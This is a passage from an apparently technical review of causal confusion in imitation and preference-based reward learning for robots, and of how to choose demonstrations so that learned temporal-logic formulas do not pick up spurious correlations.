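A longer list of features does not necessarily help. Bobu and colleagues expect a robot to make confident mistakes more often when it can express more explanations, because one of them is more likely to fit the demonstration by accident. They think only much more input from people can solve this, because eventually no single wrong explanation will fit all of it. This works only if people vary what they do.

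## Causal confusion in imitation learning and what it shares with wrong formulas

The robot that attributed a detour around a person to the laptop mistook something that accompanied the behaviour for the reason behind it. Programs that imitate actions directly make the same mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the standard study of this problem, examines behavioural cloning, in which a network trains on demonstrations to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. The network learns to do this without first inferring a formula or reward.

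### The brake light

Suppose an engineer trains two identical networks on the same recordings of a driver. Network A receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B can drive. A has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after braking, A never starts to brake.

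De Haan and colleagues explain the error with a causal graph. Let Xᵗ be everything the imitator observes at step t, split into separate variables, and let Aᵗ be the expert's action. The variables that the expert responds to are the causes of the action, and each has an arrow to Aᵗ. The other variables in Xᵗ are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], have arrows to every variable in Xᵗ. This makes Zᵗ a confounder, a common cause that can make two things correlate even if neither influences the other. A pedestrian in the road at step t − 1 makes the driver brake, which turns on the light at step t. The pedestrian is usually still there at step t, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the braking therefore correlate, although no arrow runs from the light to Aᵗ.

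Someone who switched the light on and off by hand would soon see that the driver ignores it. Such an experiment measures p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the distribution of the action when the experimenter sets the observations. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that an imitator can get all these distributions right only if it uses the correct set of variables.

Measuring a network's error on held-out demonstrations, the usual test, does not reveal the fault, because the expert is driving in those recordings too and the light still comes on at the right moments. If a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops, the light is misleading in only 20 frames: the first frame of each stop, when the driver is already braking but the light is still off, and the first frame after each stop, when the light is still on. A network that copies the light cannot drive, but it is right in 98% of frames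 and so scores higher than a network that looks for pedestrians but misreads 5% of the images, which is right in 95%.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that this account confuses causality with covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. The 20 frames show why the distinction matters. A network that recognised pedestrians perfectly would be right in all 1,000 frames, so with good enough vision and enough recordings, the correct policy would fit the data best. But the paper accepts that unlimited data would not help if the confounder were hidden from the imitator. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests such a case with a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze. The imitator cannot observe which way its body faces and instead gets a compass reading that the wind distorts. Policies that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes,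 while methods that leave it out learn to navigate the maze.

### Adding the previous action to the input

To produce the error deliberately, de Haan and colleagues gave imitators one extra input, the expert's previous action. They used MountainCar (a car that must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and the comparison networks received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it was a small symbol drawn on the screen, and the comparison networks received the original images.

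With the extra input, the networks needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had a lower error than the one that didn't, but it played worse.

These tests add the misleading variable artificially. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which networks learned to drive in the video game GTA V from an overhead view. One version also received the car's recent path.

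| Input | Perplexity on withheld data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert. The network with history predicted the expert better but covered little more than half the distance that the network without history did. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The result fits their account, but the comparison doesn't identify what in the history misled the network, and the intervention and collision figures vary so much that the two networks' ranges overlap.

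### Searching over subsets of the inputs

If an imitator has n input variables, the true causes are one of 2ⁿ subsets. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act on any of them:

1. Draw a string G of n zeros and ones at random, with a one for each input that the policy may use.
2. Multiply each input by its digit, which blanks out the excluded ones, and give the network both the result and G itself.
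3. Adjust the network to predict the expert's action, then repeat with a new G.

After training, each choice of G gives a different policy π_G. All of them come from the same demonstrations, so selecting one requires new information. One source is the return, the total reward from an episode in which the robot acts:

1. Give every input a weight of zero, which makes all subsets equally likely.
2. Draw a subset G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights.
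3. Run π_G for one episode and record the return.
4. Fit new weights by linear regression on all the subsets and returns so far.
5. After the last episode, choose the most probable subset, which contains the inputs with positive weights.

Using one weight per input avoids trying all 2ⁿ subsets, but it assumes that each input raises or lowers the return independently of the others.

The other source is the expert. The program runs a mixture of the policies, picks out the states in which they disagree most, and asks what the expert would do there. It then scores each subset by how well its policy predicts the answers. (The printed algorithm fits the weights to the prediction error and then takes the highest score, so the sign has to be reversed.)

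On MountainCar and Hopper, selection by returns and selection by expert queries both identified the correct inputs. Selection by returns took tens of episodes and performed nearly as well as networks that never saw the previous action. Selection by expert queries closed only part of the gap to those networks, but it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert to label the states an imitator reaches. For similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

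Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. Selection by returns improved play in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched networks trained on the original images with the same preprocessing.

The preprocessing was necessary because a pixel is not a meaningful variable. A second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally stood for separate things such as the ball and the paddles. To test whether this separation matters, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, so that each number combined all three. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with selection by returns, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

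Statistical analysis of the recordings could not replace these experiments. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. A standard test measures how much of this information remains once the previous state and action are known. Only 0.013 and 0.019 bits remained for the causes, and 0.027 for the nuisance variable. The previous state and action determine the car's position, so knowing the position as well adds almost no information, and someone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the expert ignores it.

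### Copycat policies

The artificial tests all used the same misleading variable, the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied how it can mislead an imitator that receives only a sequence of observations. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and setting off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except one, but on the road it would never set off. Wen and colleagues expect such copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can work out the previous action from its observations.

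They tested this on six simulated robots. Each imitator saw joint positions at two successive steps but no velocities, so it needed the earlier step to work out how the robot was moving. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the network predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's, with an error about eight times smaller for Hopper and 38 times smaller for Humanoid. Some imitators of the running robot HalfCheetah never moved from their starting position.

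The remedy is adversarial training. One part of the policy condenses the observations into a summary, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from that summary. Training rewards summaries that make this prediction fail. Since the previous and next actions are usually similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so that training removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. A penalty also limits how much information the summary can carry.

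| Robot | Plain imitation with history | With the adversary and penalty | Method of de Haan and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,336 |

The 2019 method did worse than plain imitation on all three, even with 100 extra interactions with the environment. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the observations into meaningful variables. On Hopper, the version with only the adversary had about ten times the prediction error of plain imitation on test data but earned more than twice the reward. Still, even plain imitation did better with the extra step of history than without it on five of the six robots. With camera images as input, the new method did not improve results significantly.

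### Rewards learned from preferences

Another way to teach a robot is to show people pairs of runs and ask which is better. The program learns a reward function r that explains the answers, usually by assuming that a person prefers run B to run A with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

It then trains a policy to maximise the reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for causal confusion in this process. They knew the true reward in their simulated tasks, so they could use it to answer 52,326 comparisons and to check whether the learned reward led to the right behaviour. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target; in Feeding, a robot must bring food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

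| Task | Accuracy on withheld comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In Reacher, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. In Feeding, almost every run approached the mouth from the front, so "further back" correlated with "closer to the mouth". As a result, the learned reward increased as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head.

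Removing irrelevant inputs helped in Reacher but not in Feeding. The misleading input in Feeding was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses. Hiding a relevant input did more damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, success in one Feeding test fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Performance on Itch Scratching improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot. This input is in effect an atomic proposition, which the network had not learned to infer from positions and forces.

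Two general remedies also failed. Penalising behaviour unlike the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the penalty too. After 50 more rounds of collecting comparisons that included the policy's latest runs, the reward was still accurate on test data, but the policy still performed poorly.

A smaller study, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), includes a case similar to the mug and the colour red. It uses six grid-world tasks with deliberate correlations. In one, the agent must pick up a key, and in training most keys are yellow and most other objects are not. At test time, any object can be any colour. The study's method selects the trajectories about which the reward model is most uncertain and has each one placed in a complete ranking. Its average return was higher than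 that of ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, but the evidence is weak. Each method had only five runs, and on the key task the new method averaged 11.52, compared with 10.60 for the ordinary method, which had a spread of 2.85.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Recent work disputes how much of this applies to current robot policies. Many of these are diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat test on three simulated tasks. Older regression policies again produced actions that were too easy to predict from the previous one, but diffusion policies produced actions that depended on the past much less than the expert's did. Training diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones improved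 performance, although by the 2020 account it should encourage copying.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, still found that long histories mislead policies, but they attributed this to poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and the demonstrations contain only a few of them. In one task, a robot had to enter a password and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network to track that number made it more accurate on withheld demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%.

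Their alternative gives the policy its current view and a few past images of important events, such as a button press. A vision-language model detects these events. On four real-robot tasks, this policy succeeded in 53.6% of trials on average, compared with 31.8% for the method of Torne and colleagues and 12.8% for a policy with the plain history. On a task with mugs, the policy with the plain history caught up once there were enough demonstrations.

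Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They found that, with enough data and a suitable network, long histories were less of a problem than earlier work suggested. When policies with long histories failed, it was mostly because they handled objects badly, and seldom because they lost track of what had happened. Agarwal and colleagues write that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

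*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tests whether a driving planner relies on causes or mere correlates by giving it the same one second of history with several different destinations, so that continuing as before is often wrong. The Atari test with the displayed action remains in use, for instance in *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), which trains imitators with recordings of where the expert looked.

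Causal confusion is less disputed in learning from preferences. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe comparisons between a large red box and a small blue one, in which size and colour always go together. They ask the person for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". The program turns the reason into a direction in the space where it represents runs, and trains the reward so that differences along that direction explain the person's choice. When the colours were swapped at test time, the resulting reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) explains that reward models for language models have a similar problem with features such as length and style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal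 Rubrics* (2025) treats such features as true-or-false variables, much like propositions, and adds modified comparisons to the training data.

### What wrong formulas have in common with confused imitators

A learner of temporal formulas must also choose among subsets of clauses that fit the demonstrations equally well. In the running example, D1 and D2 satisfy 16 of the 30 possible clauses, and any combination of those 16 fits, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidate formulas. In both settings, held-out demonstrations with the same correlation cannot reveal a wrong choice.

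However, the correlation between m and r is stricter than the one in the driving example. There, the light was wrong in 20 of 1,000 frames, so the recordings contained a little evidence against it. The two mug demonstrations contain no evidence against red, and better vision or a larger network would not create any.

In a formula, the dangerous correlates are those that the robot can bring about without doing the task. The brake light is an effect of braking, which is disastrous for a policy that waits for the light before it brakes but mostly harmless in a formula. If a learner returns "eventually the brake light is on" for a task that requires the car to brake, the planner can turn on the light only by braking, so the car behaves correctly as long as the bulb works. Red, by contrast, is neither a cause nor an effect of holding a mug, and the robot can satisfy F r by holding a red sponge.

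Errors also develop differently once the robot acts. An imitator's mistake changes what it observes next, which can cause another mistake. A car that fails to brake keeps its brake light off, so it keeps failing to brake. A formula does not change during a run, so its value on a given trace is always the same. But the planner searches for the optimal run that satisfies the formula, and that run may be unlike any demonstration.

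In this respect, a wrong formula resembles a learned reward more than a cloned policy. Tien and colleagues' reward was accurate on ordinary runs but failed on the runs that training produced, just as F r works until a planner finds the nearer sponge. A true-or-false formula offers some protection, because the planner gains nothing by going further once the formula holds. The Reacher arm, by contrast, could always raise its score by spinning faster. A graded version of the formula, used as a reward, may lose this protection.

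Another difference is that people can read a formula. To find out what their Pong policy used, de Haan and colleagues replaced the inputs it ignored with random values and turned the result back into images. The symbol for the previous action changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same, which showed that the policy ignored the previous action and used the ball and paddles. A reader can see that F r concerns colour without such an experiment, but can't tell from the formula whether a detector is faulty.

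### Which remedies work for formulas

Selecting candidates by their returns also works for formulas if something other than the learned formula measures success and the robot tries the candidates in a suitable scene. Suppose a planner carries out four versions of the mug formula in three kitchens, and each run scores 1 if it satisfies the teacher's intended formula. The rest of the formula stays the same, and the bowl is nearer than the mug.

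| Clauses about the object | Red mug only | Blue mug and red bowl | Blue mug only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F r | 1 | 0 | 0 (no plan exists) |
| F m ∧ F r | 1 | 1 | 0 (no plan exists) |
| Weight of F m | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight of F r | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last two rows come from the same linear regression that de Haan and colleagues use. In the original kitchen, it gives both clauses a positive weight and keeps both. In the kitchen with the red bowl, it shows that F m is necessary but leaves open whether F r is, because also fetching the bowl does not reduce the score. Only the kitchen without anything red shows that F r does harm. A score that also counted effort would show this in the kitchen with the red bowl too.

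When learning formulas, the counterpart of an expert query is to ask the expert whether a given run is acceptable. The weakness found on Atari may matter less here, because the expert judges a whole run against the task, rather than the agreement on single actions. The questions still have to include a run that some candidate formulas accept and others reject.

Removing a misleading input is even easier for formulas than for networks. Deleting r from the list of propositions rules out F r, but someone has to know that colour is irrelevant. Deletion also doesn't help with a spurious clause such as ¬w U m, because its propositions all matter elsewhere in the task. Similarly, the true reward in Feeding used the misleading input.

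The adversary used against copycats would not separate m from r, because it removes only the information that the nuisance variable adds to the target, and in these demonstrations r adds no information to m.

Formula learners already have something like the remedy of Sobol Mark and colleagues, because the labelling function reduces a run to a few events. But this reduction cannot show which of two events matters if they always occur together. More demonstrations helped policies with long histories because the new runs covered new histories. For formulas, the new runs have to vary the propositions that occurred together, and other researchers have varied the robot's starting states or the diversity of whole datasets for the same reason.

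The teacher's reasons may be the easiest remedy to transfer. If the teacher says "because it is a mug", the program can match "mug" to m and prefer F m to F r, without finding a direction in a network's internal representation. This works only if m is on the list and the teacher gives the reason that matters. A teacher who says "I picked up the red one" to describe the only mug in the room would point the program to r.

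## Choosing demonstrations that break the correlations

One correct run in which the gripper holds a blue mug and never anything red refutes F r, as well as the stricter F m ∧ F r and F(m ∧ r). No correct run can refute the looser F(m ∨ r), "hold a mug or something red".

### What correct runs cannot rule out

Each formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it. A correct demonstration is a trace in the intended formula's set, and it refutes a rival formula only if it lies outside the rival's set. No correct demonstration can therefore refute a rival whose set contains the whole intended set. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) state in *Preference-based Teaching* that, for concepts of any kind, to separate a concept from a larger one that contains it, the teacher needs a negative example or a learner that prefers the smaller concept.

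For the mug, the negative example could be the earlier run, labelled as wrong, in which the robot carries a red sponge to both places.

| Rival to F m | Compared with F m | After the correct blue-mug run | After the rejected sponge run |
|---|---|---|---|
| F r | neither stricter nor looser | out | out |
| F m ∧ F r | stricter | out | still fits |
| F(m ∧ r) | stricter | out | still fits |
| F(m ∨ r) | looser | still fits | out |

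Together the two runs leave only F m. But failures are not always available. Chou and colleagues point out that it can be unsafe to ask a demonstrator for one, such as spilling a drink or hitting an obstacle. (Carrying a sponge is harmless, and a teacher can also label mistakes that the robot makes on its own.)

The alternative is a learner that prefers strict formulas. Gao, Ries and colleagues show how much such a preference can reduce the number of examples needed, using intervals of numbers from 0 up to some limit a below 1. If the learner always picks the smallest interval that fits, the single positive example a is enough to teach it the interval. Without that preference, the teacher would need infinitely many negative examples that approach a from above. The learners from Roy's and Shah's groups have such a preference. But a learner of this kind also keeps every accidental restriction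 that the demonstrations satisfy, so the teacher has to rule out each one with a demonstration that violates it.

A learner that looks for more efficient runs, such as Chou and colleagues' learner, can also rule out looser formulas. For instance, it can reject F(m ∨ r) if the teacher walks past a nearer red bowl to fetch the mug.

### One demonstration for every unwanted clause

For a learner that prefers strict formulas, the conjunctive template reduces to the classic problem of learning a conjunction of true-or-false variables. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with the conjunction of all variables and drops any variable that is false in a positive example. Here each clause is a variable, so each demonstration in the running example becomes a list of 30 truth values. *Online Learning of k-CNF Boolean Functions* (2014) shows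 that Leslie Valiant's original version of the method can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms, as choosing the most probable conjunction under a suitable prior.

The design rule follows directly. A spurious clause survives exactly when it holds in every demonstration, so the set needs, for each unwanted clause, at least one correct demonstration that breaks it. (If the intended formula implies a clause, no correct run can break it, but adding that clause to the formula does no harm.)

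For "eventually" clauses, one run that does only what the task requires is enough. Call this run A:

{m}, {m, w}, {m, s}

In A, the mug is blue and the robot starts in the kitchen, so F r and F d are false, and every precedence constraint that requires r or d to happen before something else is false too. A violates nine of the 12 unwanted clauses that remained after D1 and D2.

The scene may not permit such a run, since every mug has some colour and the robot has to start somewhere. In that case, no extra may occur in all the demonstrations, where an extra is an incidental proposition that becomes true during a run. Let t be "the tap is running", and suppose three runs have the extras {r, d}, {d, t} and {r, t}. Any two of these runs share an extra, but no extra occurs in all three, so F r, F d and F t each fail in one run.

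A run without extras introduces coincidences of its own. The clause ¬d U m, "stay away from the doorway until you hold a mug", holds in A because the robot never goes to the doorway. G m holds too, because the mug never leaves the gripper. To break these, the teacher needs a run in which the extras come first. Call it B:

{d}, {r}, {w}, {s}, {m}

The robot passes the doorway, moves a red sponge aside, visits the sink and the shelf with an empty gripper, and finally picks up a blue mug. Of the 30 possible clauses, 13 hold in A and 15 in B. Only the four clauses that the teacher wants hold in both, whereas the pair D1 and D2 left 16.

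B looks absurd, and many teachers would call it a failure. For them, ¬w U m ("hold a mug before going to the sink") is not spurious, and the intended formula was too loose. We can therefore test a clause by looking for a run that breaks it but that the teacher would still accept. If there is none, the clause belongs in the formula.

No single run could have done the work of A and B. The robot both holds a mug and visits the sink, and whichever comes first, ¬w U m or ¬m U w holds. Ordinary conjunctions are easier, because their variables can take any combination of values. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) recounts a recipe for them by Goldman and Kearns: one positive example in which only the relevant variables are true, then one negative example for each relevant variable, with that variable alone false. The negative examples are for learners with no preference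 for strict formulas. The mug task needs three of them in addition to A and B:

- {w}, {s}, where only the mug is missing
- {m}, {m, w}, where only the shelf is missing
- {m}, {m, s}, {m, w}, where only the order is wrong

After these five runs, any learner that uses the template and fits the labels must return the intended formula or an equivalent one. (F w needs no negative example of its own, because it can't fail while ¬s U w holds.)

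The same paper notes that a single positive example is enough to teach a conjunction if the learner can assume that the teacher chose it optimally. With an ordinary teacher, this assumption would mislead the learner. Given D1, the learner would conclude that the doorway and the colour matter, because an optimal teacher would have left them out if they didn't.

### Why the rule needs a restricted template

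The template allows only finitely many formulas, so some finite set of runs can always tell apart those that differ in meaning. In full LTL this is no longer true. Suppose the teacher wants F(m ∧ w), "hold a mug at the sink", and consider a rival that asks for a mug, then the sink at the same step or later, then a mug again, and so on:

F(m ∧ F(w ∧ F(m ∧ F(w ∧ …))))

Every correct run satisfies this formula, however long the chain, because one step with both m and w can satisfy every link. In a run where m and w never occur together, each link needs a later step than the one before, so the run cannot satisfy a chain with more links than the run has steps. A chain longer than the longest rejected run therefore fits all the data, whatever rejected runs the teacher provides.

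The example comes from earlier work, which ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) extend to a complete classification in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*. For each selection of operators, they establish whether each formula has a finite set of labelled finite traces that singles it out. Some formulas have no such set if the selection contains U, or if it combines a temporal operator with both "and" and "or".

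As a remedy, they propose examples that each stand for a whole family of traces. For F(m ∧ w), the accepted pattern is "any steps, then a step with both m and w, then any steps", and the rejected pattern is "any number of steps, none with both". These two patterns single out F(m ∧ w) among all LTL formulas over m and w. A teacher can't perform every trace in a pattern, but could confirm the pattern in words.

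### Showing that an order is free

Suppose every demonstration visits each waypoint, one at a time. Each run then gives a sequence of first visits, and a learner that keeps every ordering that no run contradicts returns the orderings common to all the sequences. The teacher's requirement is a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of waypoints and leaves others free. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) presents a theorem by Dushnik and Miller that every partial order is the intersection of the complete sequences that respect it. Some set of demonstrations therefore always lets the learner recover the requirement exactly. The smallest number of demonstrations that suffices is the order dimension, a concept that *Local Boxicity and Maximum Degree* (2018) traces to Dushnik and Miller.

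Take Shah's partly ordered task, in which waypoints 1, 3 and 5 must come in that order and 2 and 4 are free. One sequence is too few, because it puts all ten pairs in some order and seven of them should be free. Two are enough:

2 4 1 3 5

1 3 5 4 2

In the upper sequence, 2 comes before 4, and both come before 1, 3 and 5. The lower sequence reverses all seven of these orders. The two sequences share only the required orders, which are 1 before 3, 1 before 5 and 3 before 5.

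A teacher who picks sequences at random rarely finds such a pair. Waypoint 2 can't lie between 1 and 3 in either run, because the other run would then have to visit it both before 1 and after 3. For the same reason, 2 and 4 must each come before all three ordered waypoints in one run and after all three in the other. Only 6 of the 20 permitted sequences meet this condition, and each has exactly one partner, so two random draws form such a pair with probability 6/20 · 1/20 = 1.5%. As calculated earlier, even ten random demonstrations leave 0.23 spurious orders on average.

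Two demonstrations also suffice for any number of waypoints with no ordering constraints, if the teacher visits them in some order and then in reverse. For separate chains, the teacher completes one chain at a time and takes the chains in the opposite order in the second demonstration, keeping the order within each chain. For branching trees, the teacher finishes each branch before starting the next, going from left to right in the first demonstration and from right to left in the second. These cases cover every set of orders that either the chain prior or the forest prior of Shah and colleagues can generate.

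Some tasks need more demonstrations. Suppose a robot has to stop three machines and open the panel in front of each. A panel can open while its own machine is still running, but only after the other two machines have stopped. To show this for panel 1, a demonstration must open panel 1 before machine 1 stops. Machines 2 and 3 must have stopped by then, and panels 2 and 3 can't open until machine 1 stops. Panels 2 and 3 therefore open after their own machines have stopped, so this demonstration can't show that they could open while those machines were running. Each panel needs its own demonstration, so three machines require three demonstrations, and n machines require n.

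### Varying several factors at once

Orders are only one kind of accident. Suppose four incidental factors have three values each: the mug's colour (red, blue, white), the entrance (hall, garden, cellar), the lighting (daylight, lamp, candles) and the mug's starting place (table, rack, windowsill). Each value is a proposition, and 1111 stands for a scene with the first value of every factor. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, define several ways to choose scenes:

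- Complete uses every combination, 3⁴ = 81 scenes.
- L starts from a base scene, here 1111, and changes one factor at a time, always returning the others to their base values. That makes 1 + 4 · 2 = 9 scenes.
- Stair also changes one factor at a time but never changes it back: 1111, 2111, 2211, 2221, 2222, 3222, 3322, 3332, 3333.
- Diagonal changes everything together: 1111, 2222, 3333.

Another design, used in industrial experiments, is an orthogonal array. In its nine scenes, each pair of values from different factors occurs together exactly once: 1111, 1222, 1333, 2123, 2231, 2312, 3132, 3213, 3321.

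All five designs rule out every clause about a single value, such as "the mug is red", because no value occurs in every scene. Two scenes with no value in common would be enough to do this. The designs also rule out clauses that join values with "and", since these are stricter. The designs differ in which "or" clauses remain and in whether two values always occur together.

| Design | Scenes | Factor changes after the first scene | Pairs of values that always coincide | Surviving "x or y" | Surviving "x or y or z" |
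|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 9 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 52 |
| Stair | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Orthogonal array | 9 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 3 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 60 |

(The counts leave out clauses that list all three values of one factor, which are true in every scene.)

Each scene in L changes at most one factor from its base value, so "the mug is red or the robot came through the hall" holds in all nine scenes. A robot that learned this clause would make a needless trip to the hall whenever it started in the garden and had to fetch a blue mug. Each of the six pairs of base values produces such a clause.

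Diagonal has a different weakness. White mugs, the cellar, candles and the windowsill always occur together, so the substitution result applies to them. This is harmless if none of the four factors matters. But suppose white mugs also need rinsing, which the full template can express as a condition (π → F ω). The three scenes can't show whether the robot should rinse white mugs or any mug it fetches after coming in through the cellar.

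The right design therefore depends on which formulas the learner can build. If it uses only clauses about single propositions, Diagonal is enough. If it allows conditions, the values must not coincide. If it allows "or", the orthogonal array rules out as much in nine scenes as Complete does in 81 for clauses of up to three values. With four values, the array also fails to rule out a few rival formulas.

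Diagonal saves demonstrations but not much preparation. Gao, Xie and colleagues measure effort in factor changes, and Diagonal and Stair require the same number. They call the measure a rough approximation, because some factors are harder to vary together than apart. If a new table surface means moving to another room, while objects are easy to swap, the L design may be simplest. It varies the objects in one room and uses the other rooms only for their tables, but it leaves "or" clauses behind.

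### What a teacher cannot vary

All these designs start from a list of suspected factors. If a factor is one of the propositions, a program can print every clause that still holds in all demonstrations, and the teacher can look for odd ones. If colour is not a proposition and affects only a detector, nothing will prompt the teacher to vary it.

Colour is a good place to start breaking correlations. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six robot policies on data in which each colour went with one object, such as blue with a star and red with a cup. They then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were in view. All six policies followed the colour more often than the object. Across all such tests, the policies typically followed colour most, then object, position, action and size. A formula learner has no such bias between m and r, but the detector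 that supplies m may well have one.

Some features are physically inseparable. A robot can't hold a mug with an open gripper, so every correct run satisfies "eventually the gripper is closed". Adding this clause to F m is harmless, but replacing F m with it is too loose, because the robot could satisfy the clause by closing its gripper on nothing. Only a labelled failure of that kind would expose the mistake.

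Other features are merely hard to vary. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives scenes and camera viewpoints as examples, and advises holding fixed whatever is inessential or hard to change while varying the rest systematically. A formula learner that prefers strict formulas will keep a clause about any factor held fixed, so the factor's proposition should also be deleted from the list, unless the factor will stay the same wherever the robot works.

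Variation can create new correlations. If a teacher uses a red mug in one kitchen and a blue mug in another, the mug's colour and the kitchen predict each other. Xing and colleagues recommend keeping factors independent, and found in one test that giving every task its own viewpoint made a policy worse. If the data already fall into separate groups, they suggest adding "bridge" demonstrations that connect the groups, such as one with the blue mug in the kitchen where the teacher had used only the red one.

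### Learners that forgive a few errors

A single separating demonstration is enough only for a learner that must fit all the data. Suppose the learner accepts any formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the traces, as the one by Gaglione and colleagues does. With r red-mug runs and s blue-mug runs, F r becomes unacceptable only when

s / (r + s) > κ

Ten red mugs then call for two blue ones at κ = 0.10 and four at κ = 0.25.

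The balance of a design now also matters. In L, the base value of each factor occurs in seven of the nine scenes, so "the mug is red" fails in only 22% of them. At κ = 0.25, all four clauses about base values remain acceptable, and repeating the whole design doesn't change the percentage. In the orthogonal array and in Diagonal, every such clause fails in two thirds of the scenes, and in Stair in at least five of nine. The two waypoint sequences are also well balanced, because each unwanted order fails in one of them, and they stay balanced if a teacher repeats both equally often.

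### Whether teachers choose such sets

Machine teaching is the study of how to compute good examples for a known learner. Xu, Chen and Topcu apply it to a version of LTL with time bounds in *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences* (2020). Finding even the best next example by exhaustive search takes time that grows exponentially with the time span of the task. Their program instead solves a sequence of integer programming problems and comes close to the optimum. It teaches considerably better when it can adapt each example to the learner's current hypotheses. A person who records all the demonstrations in advance, without seeing any candidate formula, has no such program to choose them and gets no feedback from the learner.

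There is little direct evidence on how people teach temporal tasks unprompted, but large robot datasets suggest that variety doesn't come about by itself. Xing and colleagues measured 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open robot dataset, and found each far less varied than common image datasets. Even DROID, which was designed to be diverse, was less varied by several orders of magnitude. But these teams were recording data for neural networks and had no particular rival explanation to rule out.

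Shah and colleagues' table-setting data are more relevant to the question. The six participants could put the cutlery down in any order. If they had wanted to show this freedom, they would have put the spoon down before the fork about half the time when both were needed, but they did so in only four of the 71 demonstrations. They might have alternated if someone had told them that the robot would treat a regular order as a rule.

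## What experiments show about varied demonstrations

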